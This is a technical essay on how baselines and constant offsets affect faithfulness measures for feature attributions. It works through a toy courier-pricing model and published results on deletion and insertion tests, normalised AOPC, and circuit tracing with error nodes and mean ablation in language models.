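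The model's constant cancels in every change of output, so it can't affect sensitivity-n. The baseline behind the attributions can. Let the courier also charge 1 per kilogram, and let the customer's parcel weigh 5 kilograms. Setting distance, parcels and weight to zero one at a time lowers the price by 8, 3 and 5. Now score attributions measured from the average order:

| Average weight | Attributions | Correlation with 8, 3, 5 |
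| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 kg | 2, −3, −1 | 1 |
| 1 kg | 2, −3, 4 | 0.61 |

Both lists are exactly right for their own baseline. The first gets a perfect score only because its baseline happens to subtract 6 from every feature. All the sets in one test have the same number of features, so an equal shift changes every sum by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does not ignore even an equal shift. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual change:

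infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the attribution, which in this formula acts as a list of slopes. With on/off switches, I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the features that were switched off. If we set the courier's original two features to zero one at a time, (8, 3) has an infidelity of 0 and (2, −3) has an infidelity of 36. If we set them to their averages instead, the two scores swap.

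Infidelity has no intercept, which is correct here because the output doesn't change when the input doesn't, so the right line passes through zero. Switching off distance, parcels or both lowers the courier's price by 8, 3 and 11 respectively. A regression without an intercept on these changes gives slopes of exactly 8 and 3, while the same regression on the prices themselves gave 14.67 and 9.67.

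Yeh and colleagues show that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of the perturbation I. It is the gradient when I makes very small changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values when I changes random sets of features with the Shapley weights. If I is always the full difference from one baseline, every complete attribution has an infidelity of 0, including an equal split of 5.5 each for the courier's order.

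The measures respond to constants as follows:

| Measure | Same constant added to every output | Same constant added to every attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity-n, exact equality | No effect | Breaks the equality |
| Sensitivity-n, scored by correlation | No effect | No effect |
| Infidelity | No effect | Changes the score |
| Surrogate's squared error, with fitted intercept | No effect | Changes the score |
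| Surrogate's squared error, no intercept | Changes the fit and the score | Changes the score |

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write eight measures in a common form. Seven use differences in output, and the other, which restores features in order of their attributions, uses the output itself. All eight take only a list of attributions or a set of selected features as the explanation, so changing the intercept a method reports would not change its score.

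The measures can still disagree after the constants are aligned. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features that returns 20 when all are on and 0 when all are off. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. An attribution that lists exactly these drops has an infidelity of 0, but it ranks last of three attributions both when the test removes the top two features and when it keeps only those two. The baseline output is 0 throughout, so the disagreement comes entirely from interactions between features and from what each test measures.

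### Claims about the whole output

A score should include the intercept when the explanation is meant to account for the whole output. For example, a surrogate meant to predict the courier's prices needs the intercept of 10, because the feature contributions of 8 and 3 add up to only 11 and the customer pays 21.

Carmichael and Scheirer make a claim of this kind when they treat the sum of an explainer's contributions as its prediction, to test whether explainers that predict well are also faithful. For the courier's order, SHAP's contributions sum to −1 without its constant and to 21 with it. Carmichael and Scheirer report rank correlations from 0.2 to 1.0 between accuracy and faithfulness, but they describe the faithfulness measure as cosine similarity in the text and as cosine distance beside the table, which would reverse the meaning of the correlations. Their conclusion that an accurate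 explainer need not be faithful holds either way, because an equal split of 5.5 and 5.5 plus the constant of 10 predicts this customer's price perfectly, whatever each feature actually contributed.

The constant should be left out of claims about a difference. American lenders who refuse credit must state the principal reasons, and a constant that applies to every applicant can't be one of them. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which uses Shapley values to divide the score difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the features. The official guidance gives two example methods, one comparing the applicant with the average of those who only just passed and the other with the average of all applicants. These amount to different baselines, and a lender could name different reasons for the same refusal under each,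 so a test of its notices has to use the lender's own baseline.

Even when the intercept counts, it should have its own line in the results. If we put the offset in front of the courier's two attributions, the lists become (10, 8, 3) and (22, 2, −3), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.23 to 0.77. If the fixed charge is 100 higher, the similarity reaches 0.997, although the parcel still raises the price according to one list and lowers it according to the other.

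## Deletion and insertion tests: the baseline picks the winner

The best-known faithfulness tests ignore the sizes of the attributions and use only their order. A deletion test replaces an input's features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. If the features that matter have the highest attributions, the output drops quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a large area is good.

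Take the courier's price, f = 10 + 2a + 3b, for one parcel over 4 kilometres, and let the test replace features with zero:

| Test | Prices, distance first | Prices, parcels first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 21, 13, 10 | 21, 18, 10 |
| Insertion | 10, 18, 21 | 10, 13, 21 |

If we score each curve by its average after the starting point, deleting distance first scores 11.5 and deleting parcels first scores 14. Inserting distance first scores 19.5 and inserting parcels first scores 17. Putting distance first is better in both tests, and it matches the order of the attributions, which are 8 for distance and 3 for parcels.

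Every deletion curve in the table ends at 10 and every insertion curve starts there, because 10 is the price with everything replaced. The test therefore has its own offset. If the fixed charge were 110, the deletion scores would be 111.5 and 114, which look almost equal, although the gap between them would be the same as before.

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the k most important features gives the same input as removing all the others. An insertion curve is therefore the deletion curve for the reverse order, read backwards.

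### One winner for each replacement

In a linear model, replacing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the coefficient, xᵢ the feature's value and rᵢ the replacement. Replacing the features with the largest drops first minimizes the area under the deletion curve, so the best order ranks features by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the integrated gradients attribution with r as the baseline.

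The test could instead replace features with random values, from 0 to 10 kilometres for the distance and from 0 to 2 for the parcel count. These values average 5 kilometres and 1 parcel. On average, replacing the distance raises the price by 2 and replacing the parcel count leaves it unchanged.

| Replacement | Distance first | Parcels first | Better order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 13, 10 (average 11.5) | 18, 10 (average 14) | Distance first |
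| Random value | 23, 23 (average 23) | 21, 23 (average 22) | Parcels first |

Gradient times input ranks distance first, with 8 against 3, and the plain gradient ranks parcels first, with 3 against 2. So gradient times input wins with zeros and the plain gradient wins with random values, although the model, the order and the attributions are the same in both tests. The plain gradient's win is also partly luck, because the attributions measured from 5 kilometres and 1 parcel are −2 for distance and 0 for parcels, which puts parcels first as well.

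Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of the result in the first row. For any linear model and zero replacement, four methods give the best possible deletion score: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time) and RISE. RISE switches features on and off at random and gives each feature the average output over the copies in which it is on. For the courier's order, RISE gives 19.5 to distance and 17 to parcels. Both numbers include the fixed charge of 10, and they add up to 36.5, although the price is 21. The deletion test doesn't penalise this because RISE still ranks the features correctly.

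They also state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. That result seems backwards. The noise averages ½, so adding it raises the courier's price by 1 for distance and by 1.5 for parcels. Distance first gives 22 and 23.5, and parcels first gives 22.5 and 23.5. Distance first is better because its average is lower, but the plain gradient puts parcels first. The proof treats added noise as if it lowered the output, as a zero does. Their experiments also replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them, so the rule with wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) applies. The main claim still holds, since the best order depends on the replacement.

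Sarpong and Commey draw their curves for features in decreasing order of absolute attribution, which causes another problem. Measured from the average order, the courier's attributions are 2 for distance and −3 for parcels, so parcels would go first. Replacing parcels with its average raises the output from 21 to 24, and replacing distance then lowers it to 22. Starting with distance would have given 19 and then 22. A correct attribution loses even in a test that uses its own baseline, because deleting a feature that lowers the output makes the output rise.

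### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels. The 11 replacements included zeros, average colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency information scrambled. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one replacement to the next, as it also did on a vision transformer.

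The insertion rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings on ResNet-50, but only slightly more stable on the transformer, where they depended far more on the replacement. Picard and colleagues don't count the stability on ResNet-50 in insertion's favour, because on average 80 per cent of the area under the curve comes from images that are still unlike anything the network saw in training. They say the winning methods are those that get the network out of this state in the fewest steps.

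Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give a compact example with three methods:

| Replacement | Most important removed first | Least important removed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, integrated gradients |
| Pixels painted in by a diffusion model | LRP, plain gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

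Each cell lists the methods from best to worst. Integrated gradients comes first in two cells and last in the other two. A researcher who reported only one cell could honestly recommend the method or advise against it, depending on the cell.

A change of winner matters less when the scores are close. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, explained a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. These are some of their deletion scores, where lower is better:

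| Ranking of image patches | Black | Image's lowest intensity | White | Attention mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout scores best with black patches and Grad-CAM with white ones, but the gaps are well within the margins of error. With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as any method, so the test barely distinguishes a good explanation from none. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed-value replacement in general, but in their results the problem is severe only with black patches.

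They prefer the attention mask, which stops the transformer from using a patch, so nobody has to choose a replacement colour. This works only for models that can skip part of their input. They also favour the mask because it separates the methods most clearly, but a wide spread of scores doesn't show that the ranking is right. The curve still ends at whatever the network outputs when every patch is masked.

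### Removing information without making nonsense

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the information in the pixels but leave an image the network can still handle. They measure removal by how far the network's raw class scores fall. They measure how unnatural an image is by the distance between the network's internal features for it and those for the nearest training image.

None of the usual replacements did well on both. Those that removed more information also took the images further from the training data. Picard and colleagues also gave ResNet-50 images that consisted only of the replacement, and for several replacements the network often assigned these images to a class with confidence. A deletion curve that ends on such an image partly measures the network's response to the replacement.

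Realistic filler has the opposite fault. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly ranks the snow first. An inpainting model will replace the snow with more snow. The output stays high, so the correct attribution gets a bad score.

What counts as empty also depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. The first network's predictions became uncertain when they covered much of an image with the average colour. The second had learned to ignore blank patches and kept predicting the right class.

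Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate baseline image for each network. They start from the average frequency content of the training images and adjust the arrangement of those frequencies until the activities in the network's penultimate layer are as close to zero as possible. If those activities are exactly zero, the class scores for this image equal the last layer's bias terms, so the test's offset is a known set of parameters instead of the network's output for a black square.

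This baseline removed information more efficiently than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. That improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. The optimisation also applies to the complete baseline image, while most steps of a deletion test mix pieces of it with pieces of a photograph. These mixtures may look unnatural, and the baseline pieces may still carry information. A better trade-off also doesn't prove that the method that scores best with this baseline is the most faithful.

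### Subtracting the end value

An obvious repair is to subtract the end value from the score and divide by the distance between the two ends of the curve:

rescaled score = (score − end value) / (starting value − end value)

With zero replacement, the courier's deletion scores of 11.5 and 14 become 0.14 and 0.36. A fixed charge of 110 gives the same two numbers, so the constant no longer hides the difference between the scores.

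For a single input, this can't change which method wins as long as the output falls overall. If the output rises, the denominator is negative and the ranking flips. That happens to the courier's order when the replacement is the average order, because the price rises from 21 to 22. The better score, 20.5, becomes 1.5, and the worse score, 23, becomes −1.

Averaging over several inputs can also change the winner. Let one method always rank distance first and another always rank parcels first, and test both on two orders with zero replacement:

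| Order | Distance first, raw | Parcels first, raw | Distance first, rescaled | Parcels first, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 km, 1 parcel | 11.5 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 1 km, 2 parcels | 13 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Average | 12.25 | 12.5 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Ranking distance first wins on the raw scores, and ranking parcels first wins on the rescaled ones. Rescaling gives both orders equal weight, while the raw average gives more weight to the expensive one.

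In work on text, researchers often judge a rationale, a set of words that is supposed to justify the classification. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when it sees only those words. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) proposes normalising it by the "null difference", the gap between the output for the full text and for an empty one. In the formula that *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) gives, as long as no shortened text beats the full one, this comes to

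normalised sufficiency = (p(rationale) − p(empty)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

where p is the probability of the predicted class. If the full text gets 0.9, the rationale 0.8 and the empty text 0.8 as well, the raw sufficiency is 0.9 but the normalised one is 0. Something like this happened with comments that contained no personal attack. Human rationales for that class were short or empty and yet scored high, because the model's default answer was already "no attack". The normalised scores showed that these rationales were barely more informative than no words at all. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) still uses this normalisation for cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with a fully masked text as the zero point.

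For regression, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) measures the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends, instead of the area between the curve and the horizontal axis. In the courier example, the line passes through 15.5 after one replacement. The curve is 2.5 below the line at that point if distance is replaced first and 2.5 above it if parcels is replaced first, whatever the fixed charge. In an additive model, the line is also the average curve over random orders, so a method that ranks features at random scores zero on average.

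Blücher and colleagues cancel the end value in another way. They take the area when the least important features are removed first and subtract the area when the most important are removed first. For distance first, this symmetric relevance gain is 14 − 11.5 = 2.5, and the fixed charge cancels. They report consistent rankings over 40 replacement strategies. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 10 replacements and 12 methods and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. They suspect that the original set lacked replacements that remove a lot of information. The courier example supports Picard and colleagues, because using random values as the replacement changes the gain for distance first to 22 − 23 = −1. The subtraction removes the test's offset, but the drop for each feature still depends on what replaces it.

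### Models change places more than methods do

Fixing both ends of the curve doesn't make scores comparable between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four on/off features. The first has coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both return 1 when all features are on and 0 when all are off. On AOPC, the average drop in output over the steps of a deletion test, where higher is better, the true attributions score 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because most of its output depends on one feature.

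Their remedy is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order of the features could achieve for the same model and input, and to place the actual score between these limits:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

True attributions then score 1 on both linear models. (The paper's displayed formula is misprinted and subtracts the highest value, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest.) The limits vary widely in practice. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

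Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and five collections of text. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means the order did not change. The comprehensiveness test removes the most important words first, and the sufficiency test removes the least important words first.

| Texts | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
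| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mainly changed the order of the models. The correlation of 0.25 means that more than a third of the model pairs swapped places. The order of the methods changed less, and their correlation of 0.81 means that about one pair in ten swapped. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare unnormalised scores across models, and those conclusions now look doubtful. Comparisons of methods on a single model are less affected by this problem. Normalising does not address the choice of replacement, which stayed the same throughout (a mask token, or an end-of-sequence token for GPT-2).

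### When the test shares the method's baseline

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes a single word and records the change computes the same number as leave-one-out, which scores each word by that change. Such a test would measure how closely a method resembles leave-one-out rather than how faithful the method is.

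They supported this with a sentiment classifier and three methods. Marg replaces a word with alternatives that a language model considers likely. HEDGE scores a group of words by padding out all the others. Higher is better:

| What the test does | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the important words | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Replaces them with likely words | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
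| Pads the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.978 | 0.928 |

Every method beats the others on the test that most resembles it. HEDGE needed a larger change to the test than the other methods did, because its test changes both which words the program replaces and what replaces them. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such tests to rank attribution methods.

More recent work sometimes openly accepts the resemblance between method and test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests based on probabilities, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing a feature. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the area under the two curves directly and uses insertion minus deletion as its measure of faithfulness, so its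 method is built to score highly on that measure.

But a method that resembles the test may not win when features interact. One of Edin and colleagues' models returns 0.7 if either of two features is on, plus 0.3 if either of two others is on. With all four on, removing any single feature changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each of them zero and can't rank them. The best order removes both features in the first pair and then both in the second, which a deletion test over many steps can detect but single removals can't.

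There is also a good reason to match the test's replacement values to the attribution baseline. The attributions (8, 3) explain why the courier's price is above that of the zero order, and a test with zero replacement checks that. If we tested them with random values instead, they would lose because they don't explain a difference they were never meant to explain. Cui and Fan's attribution error was unfair to ODAM in the same way. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic images whose background colour is (20, 20, 20), which makes that colour the correct baseline by construction. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the faithfulness tests with that baseline and failed with the usual black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same to a person.

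The match is therefore proper when the user wants the comparison that both the method and the test make. It becomes unfair when a researcher gives several methods different baselines, tests them all with one of those baselines, and reports the winner as the most faithful method in general. Giving each method its own matching test doesn't produce a ranking either. If we keep the signs, both of the courier's lists put distance first, which is the best order with zeros and with averages. But the scores of 11.5 and 20.5 come from different tests. For a fair ranking, the methods and the test must share one baseline. Any remaining differences then come from how the methods treat interactions or from numerical error. The plain gradient has no baseline to match, and a deletion test with any replacement evaluates it on something it doesn't measure.

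## Language models: biases, error nodes and the empty circuit

A language model continues a text by giving every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit. To explain a score, researchers often divide it among the model's internal activations instead of the words of the prompt. The score is still the sum of an offset, attributions and a residual, but choosing a baseline is harder because a zero activation, unlike a black image, has no obvious meaning.

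### Biases and error nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method that the AI company Anthropic uses to trace such scores through its models. Much of a transformer's computation happens in multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLPs using millions of learned features, of which only a hundred or two are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", features for the word "Digital" activate features for writing a D.

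For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers constant. The features then influence each other linearly, and each feature's total input is a sum of contributions:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. Error nodes hold the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it. Adding these differences back makes the rewritten model's logits match the original's exactly.

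*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to other language models and computes each contribution as the source's output times the target's slope with respect to that output. This is gradient times input applied inside the network, so it leaves out the bias terms. Suppose a feature receives 5 from earlier features, 2 from tokens, 1 from error nodes and −3 from biases, for a total of 5.

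Papers differ in where they put the −3. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a forerunner of the method, gives the bias vectors their own nodes, so the contributions sum to 5. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extends the method to image generators and collects all the constants in one number outside the graph, so the contributions in the graph sum to 8 and the offset is −3. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* also leaves out bias nodes, listing only features, error nodes and tokens as sources.

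The formulas Ameisen and colleagues give for their transcoder contain no biases. Its features have thresholds instead, so a total above the threshold passes through unchanged and a lower one becomes 0. In the example of the courier's free kilometre, a unit with a bias of −1 turns 4 kilometres into 3, while a unit with a threshold of 1 leaves them at 4, so no constant is left over. But the original MLPs may add constants of their own, and any that the features don't reproduce end up in the error nodes.

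A bias is the same for every prompt and can be read from the model's parameters. Unlike a bias, an error node is unexplained. Its value changes from prompt to prompt, and although it can be computed exactly by subtraction, nobody knows how to interpret the resulting numbers. It also has no inputs in the graph, so it can't be traced back to the prompt.

### How much passes through error nodes

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the error was 21.7 per cent. Reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer when the error nodes are left out. Without these nodes, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

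Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for the share that error nodes take in a graph. The completeness score (unrelated to the completeness property) is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads all the way back to the prompt's tokens. They give both for a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

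| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer (each feature can write to all later layers) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer (each feature writes to one layer) | 0.78 | 0.37 |

In the cross-layer graph, 39 per cent of the influence on the output therefore starts at error nodes. The replacement scores differ much more than the completeness scores because errors compound along a path. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from known sources, a two-step path keeps 64 per cent and a four-step path keeps 41 per cent. Per-layer graphs have longer paths. For another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

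These shares depend on what the graph includes. Each share is the absolute value of one input to a node divided by the sum of the absolute values of all its inputs. In the example above, error nodes supply 1/8 of the input if the graph leaves out the biases and 1/11 if the biases have their own node, although the model and the error are the same.

The size of the error also depends on how much of the graph a reader is willing to look at. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less influential nodes and count them as error. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes has a completeness score of 0.87, while one of 27 nodes scores 0.58. Like LIME's limit on the number of features, this moves known contributions into the leftover. Mazur and colleagues instead put the contributions they cut into a separate error node.

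The error nodes make the match with the original model exact, but only for the prompt in question, because they are fixed while the transcoder's real error changes with the activations. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges elsewhere. When they disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4 and grew quickly over further layers.

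Error nodes sometimes hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

A graph with few error nodes can also omit an essential part of the explanation, because the method holds attention weights constant and doesn't explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The error nodes don't reflect this omission, because the contributions add up correctly given the attention weights.

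### Subtracting the empty circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, look for a circuit, a small set of internal nodes that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. They find features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation from a few active features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, b is the bias (the offset) and ε is the error. Marks and colleagues include the features and the errors in their circuits. They don't need a node for b because it is the same for every input. But switching off every feature and removing the error leaves the activation at b, not at zero.

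Their main test is subject-verb agreement. A model reads "The parents" and should prefer "are" to "is". To evaluate a circuit C, they replace the activity of every node outside it with that node's average over the data, which they call mean ablation. They then measure the preference m for one verb form over the other and compute

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its average value. The empty circuit's output is the offset of the test. It represents what the model can do if it knows the task but not the sentence. The formula subtracts it for the same reason that the normalised score for rationales subtracts the output for an empty text.

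A model with two units shows what the subtraction does. Let its preference for "are" be

m = 4u + v − 4

The unit u is 2 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and v is 2 in every sentence. The preference is then 6 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one, so the model picks the right verb both times. If half of the sentences have plural subjects, u averages 1. For a plural subject, the scores are:

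| Units kept | m, others set to zero | m / 6 | Faithfulness | m, others set to average | m / 6 | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −4 | −67% | 0% | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| u | 4 | 67% | 80% | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| v | −2 | −33% | 20% | 2 | 33% | 0% |
| Both | 6 | 100% | 100% | 6 | 100% | 100% |

A circuit with no units scores 33 per cent under mean ablation if we leave out the subtraction. When we include it, this empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 100 per cent, whichever replacement we use.

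Even after the subtraction, zero ablation and mean ablation give v different amounts of credit. Zero ablation gives it a fifth because the score would be 2 lower without it. Mean ablation gives it none because v never differs from its average. On this data, v behaves like a bias term even though it is an activation. A researcher should count v when explaining the model's whole preference, but leave it out when explaining how the model tells plural from singular. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* warns that zero-ablating a part of the network that is constant on a task is likely to give a very bad faithfulness score, while replacing it with its value from another input gives a very good one.

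Mean ablation can also give the empty circuit the same score as the full model. If we average the preference for "are" over both kinds of sentence, the full model gets (6 − 2)/2 = 2, the empty circuit also gets 2, and faithfulness is 0/0. Measuring the preference for the correct verb avoids this, because the full model then averages 4 and the empty circuit averages 0.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters, as it does for rescaled deletion scores. Marks and colleagues average first, then divide. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports a substantial difference between the two orders for a circuit that predicts which of two names comes next.

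Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and that 500 were enough for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half of the behaviour with neurons took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These results leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

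Some nodes in those small circuits are error nodes, and each holds an entire vector that no feature accounts for. Marks and colleagues say this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, severely disrupted the model. Removing only the ones in the attention layers and MLPs did less damage. A high faithfulness score for a circuit with error nodes therefore doesn't mean people understand that share of the behaviour.

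### Neurons and a change of attribution method

Neurons need no error nodes because they are the model's own activations, not an approximation of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons looked so inefficient in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the MLP's output, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller on the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B.

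Learned features still had a slight lead over neurons when the nodes were ranked with integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues had used. The baseline was each node's activity for the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The lead disappeared when RelP replaced integrated gradients, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Much like LibraGrad, RelP holds some quantities constant and halves the gradient at multiplications. It needed one backward pass through the network, while integrated gradients used ten.

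Arora and colleagues prove that RelP preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. This holds when the baseline is zero, but not in general when the paired sentences serve as baselines. If the courier charges 2 per parcel-kilometre, the halved slopes for one parcel over 4 kilometres are 1 for distance and 4 for parcels. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 4 and 4, as under LibraGrad. With a baseline of 3 parcels over 2 kilometres, they are 2 and −8, which sum to −6, but the price difference is 8 − 12 = −4.

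RelP's better results are therefore some evidence that a method need not satisfy completeness to find good circuits. The evidence is limited because ten steps may be too few for integrated gradients in a deep network.

The tests used mean ablation and the same empty-circuit correction as Marks and colleagues. When there are no paired sentences, Arora and colleagues compute attributions from a baseline of zero but still test most circuits with mean ablation. This mismatch can change which unit a search selects. Suppose v in the two-unit model is always 10 and the constant is −12. The model's preferences don't change, but with a baseline of zero, v's attribution is now 10 and u's is 8 for a plural subject. A search for the best single unit would choose v, whose faithfulness under mean ablation is 0, over u, whose faithfulness is 100 per cent.

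Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold without pairs. The mismatch applies to both neurons and learned features, so it doesn't necessarily favour either. It could still make both kinds of circuit larger than necessary by including nodes that are always active.

### Choosing a zero inside the network

Zero has a clear meaning for some activations. A learned feature at zero is absent, and a ReLU neuron at zero is off. For the residual stream, zero is just one point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A researcher who writes the network's biases as extra activations that always equal 1 must also decide whether the baseline sets them to zero.

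The average activation avoids this question but causes another problem. Suppose a unit is 0 for half of the inputs and 4 for the other half, and the next layer computes ReLU(z − 2) from it. The averages are 2 in the first layer and 1 in the second, but applying the second layer to the first average gives ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. When the first unit is 4, the second returns 2, so attributions measured from the first layer's average sum to 2 − 0 = 2, while those measured from the second layer's average sum to 2 − 1 = 1. Both sets are complete, but they can't be linked across the layers because their totals differ.

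A zero baseline has the same problem if a layer returns something other than 0 for an input of 0, as a sigmoid does. A baseline taken from a real input avoids this problem because each layer's baseline is computed from the previous layer's. Cui and Fan's black image and the paired sentences both work this way. But the attributions then explain only how the two inputs differ, and a researcher needs a suitable second input for every prompt.

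The baseline also affects which direction in activation space receives the attribution. Except for neurons and similar units, the coordinates inside a network are arbitrary, so a method should ideally give consistent results after a rotation, as integrated gradients does. If one axis points from the baseline to the activation, it receives all the attribution, because the other coordinates don't change along the path between them. For an activation of (3, 4), this direction is (3, 4) if the baseline is zero and (0, 4) if the baseline is (3, 0).

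For a single prompt, this result adds almost nothing, since it only restates where the activation lies relative to the baseline. Researchers need many prompts to see which directions the network reuses. But averaging signed attributions across prompts lets positive and negative values cancel, and averaging their squares prevents this but no longer satisfies completeness.

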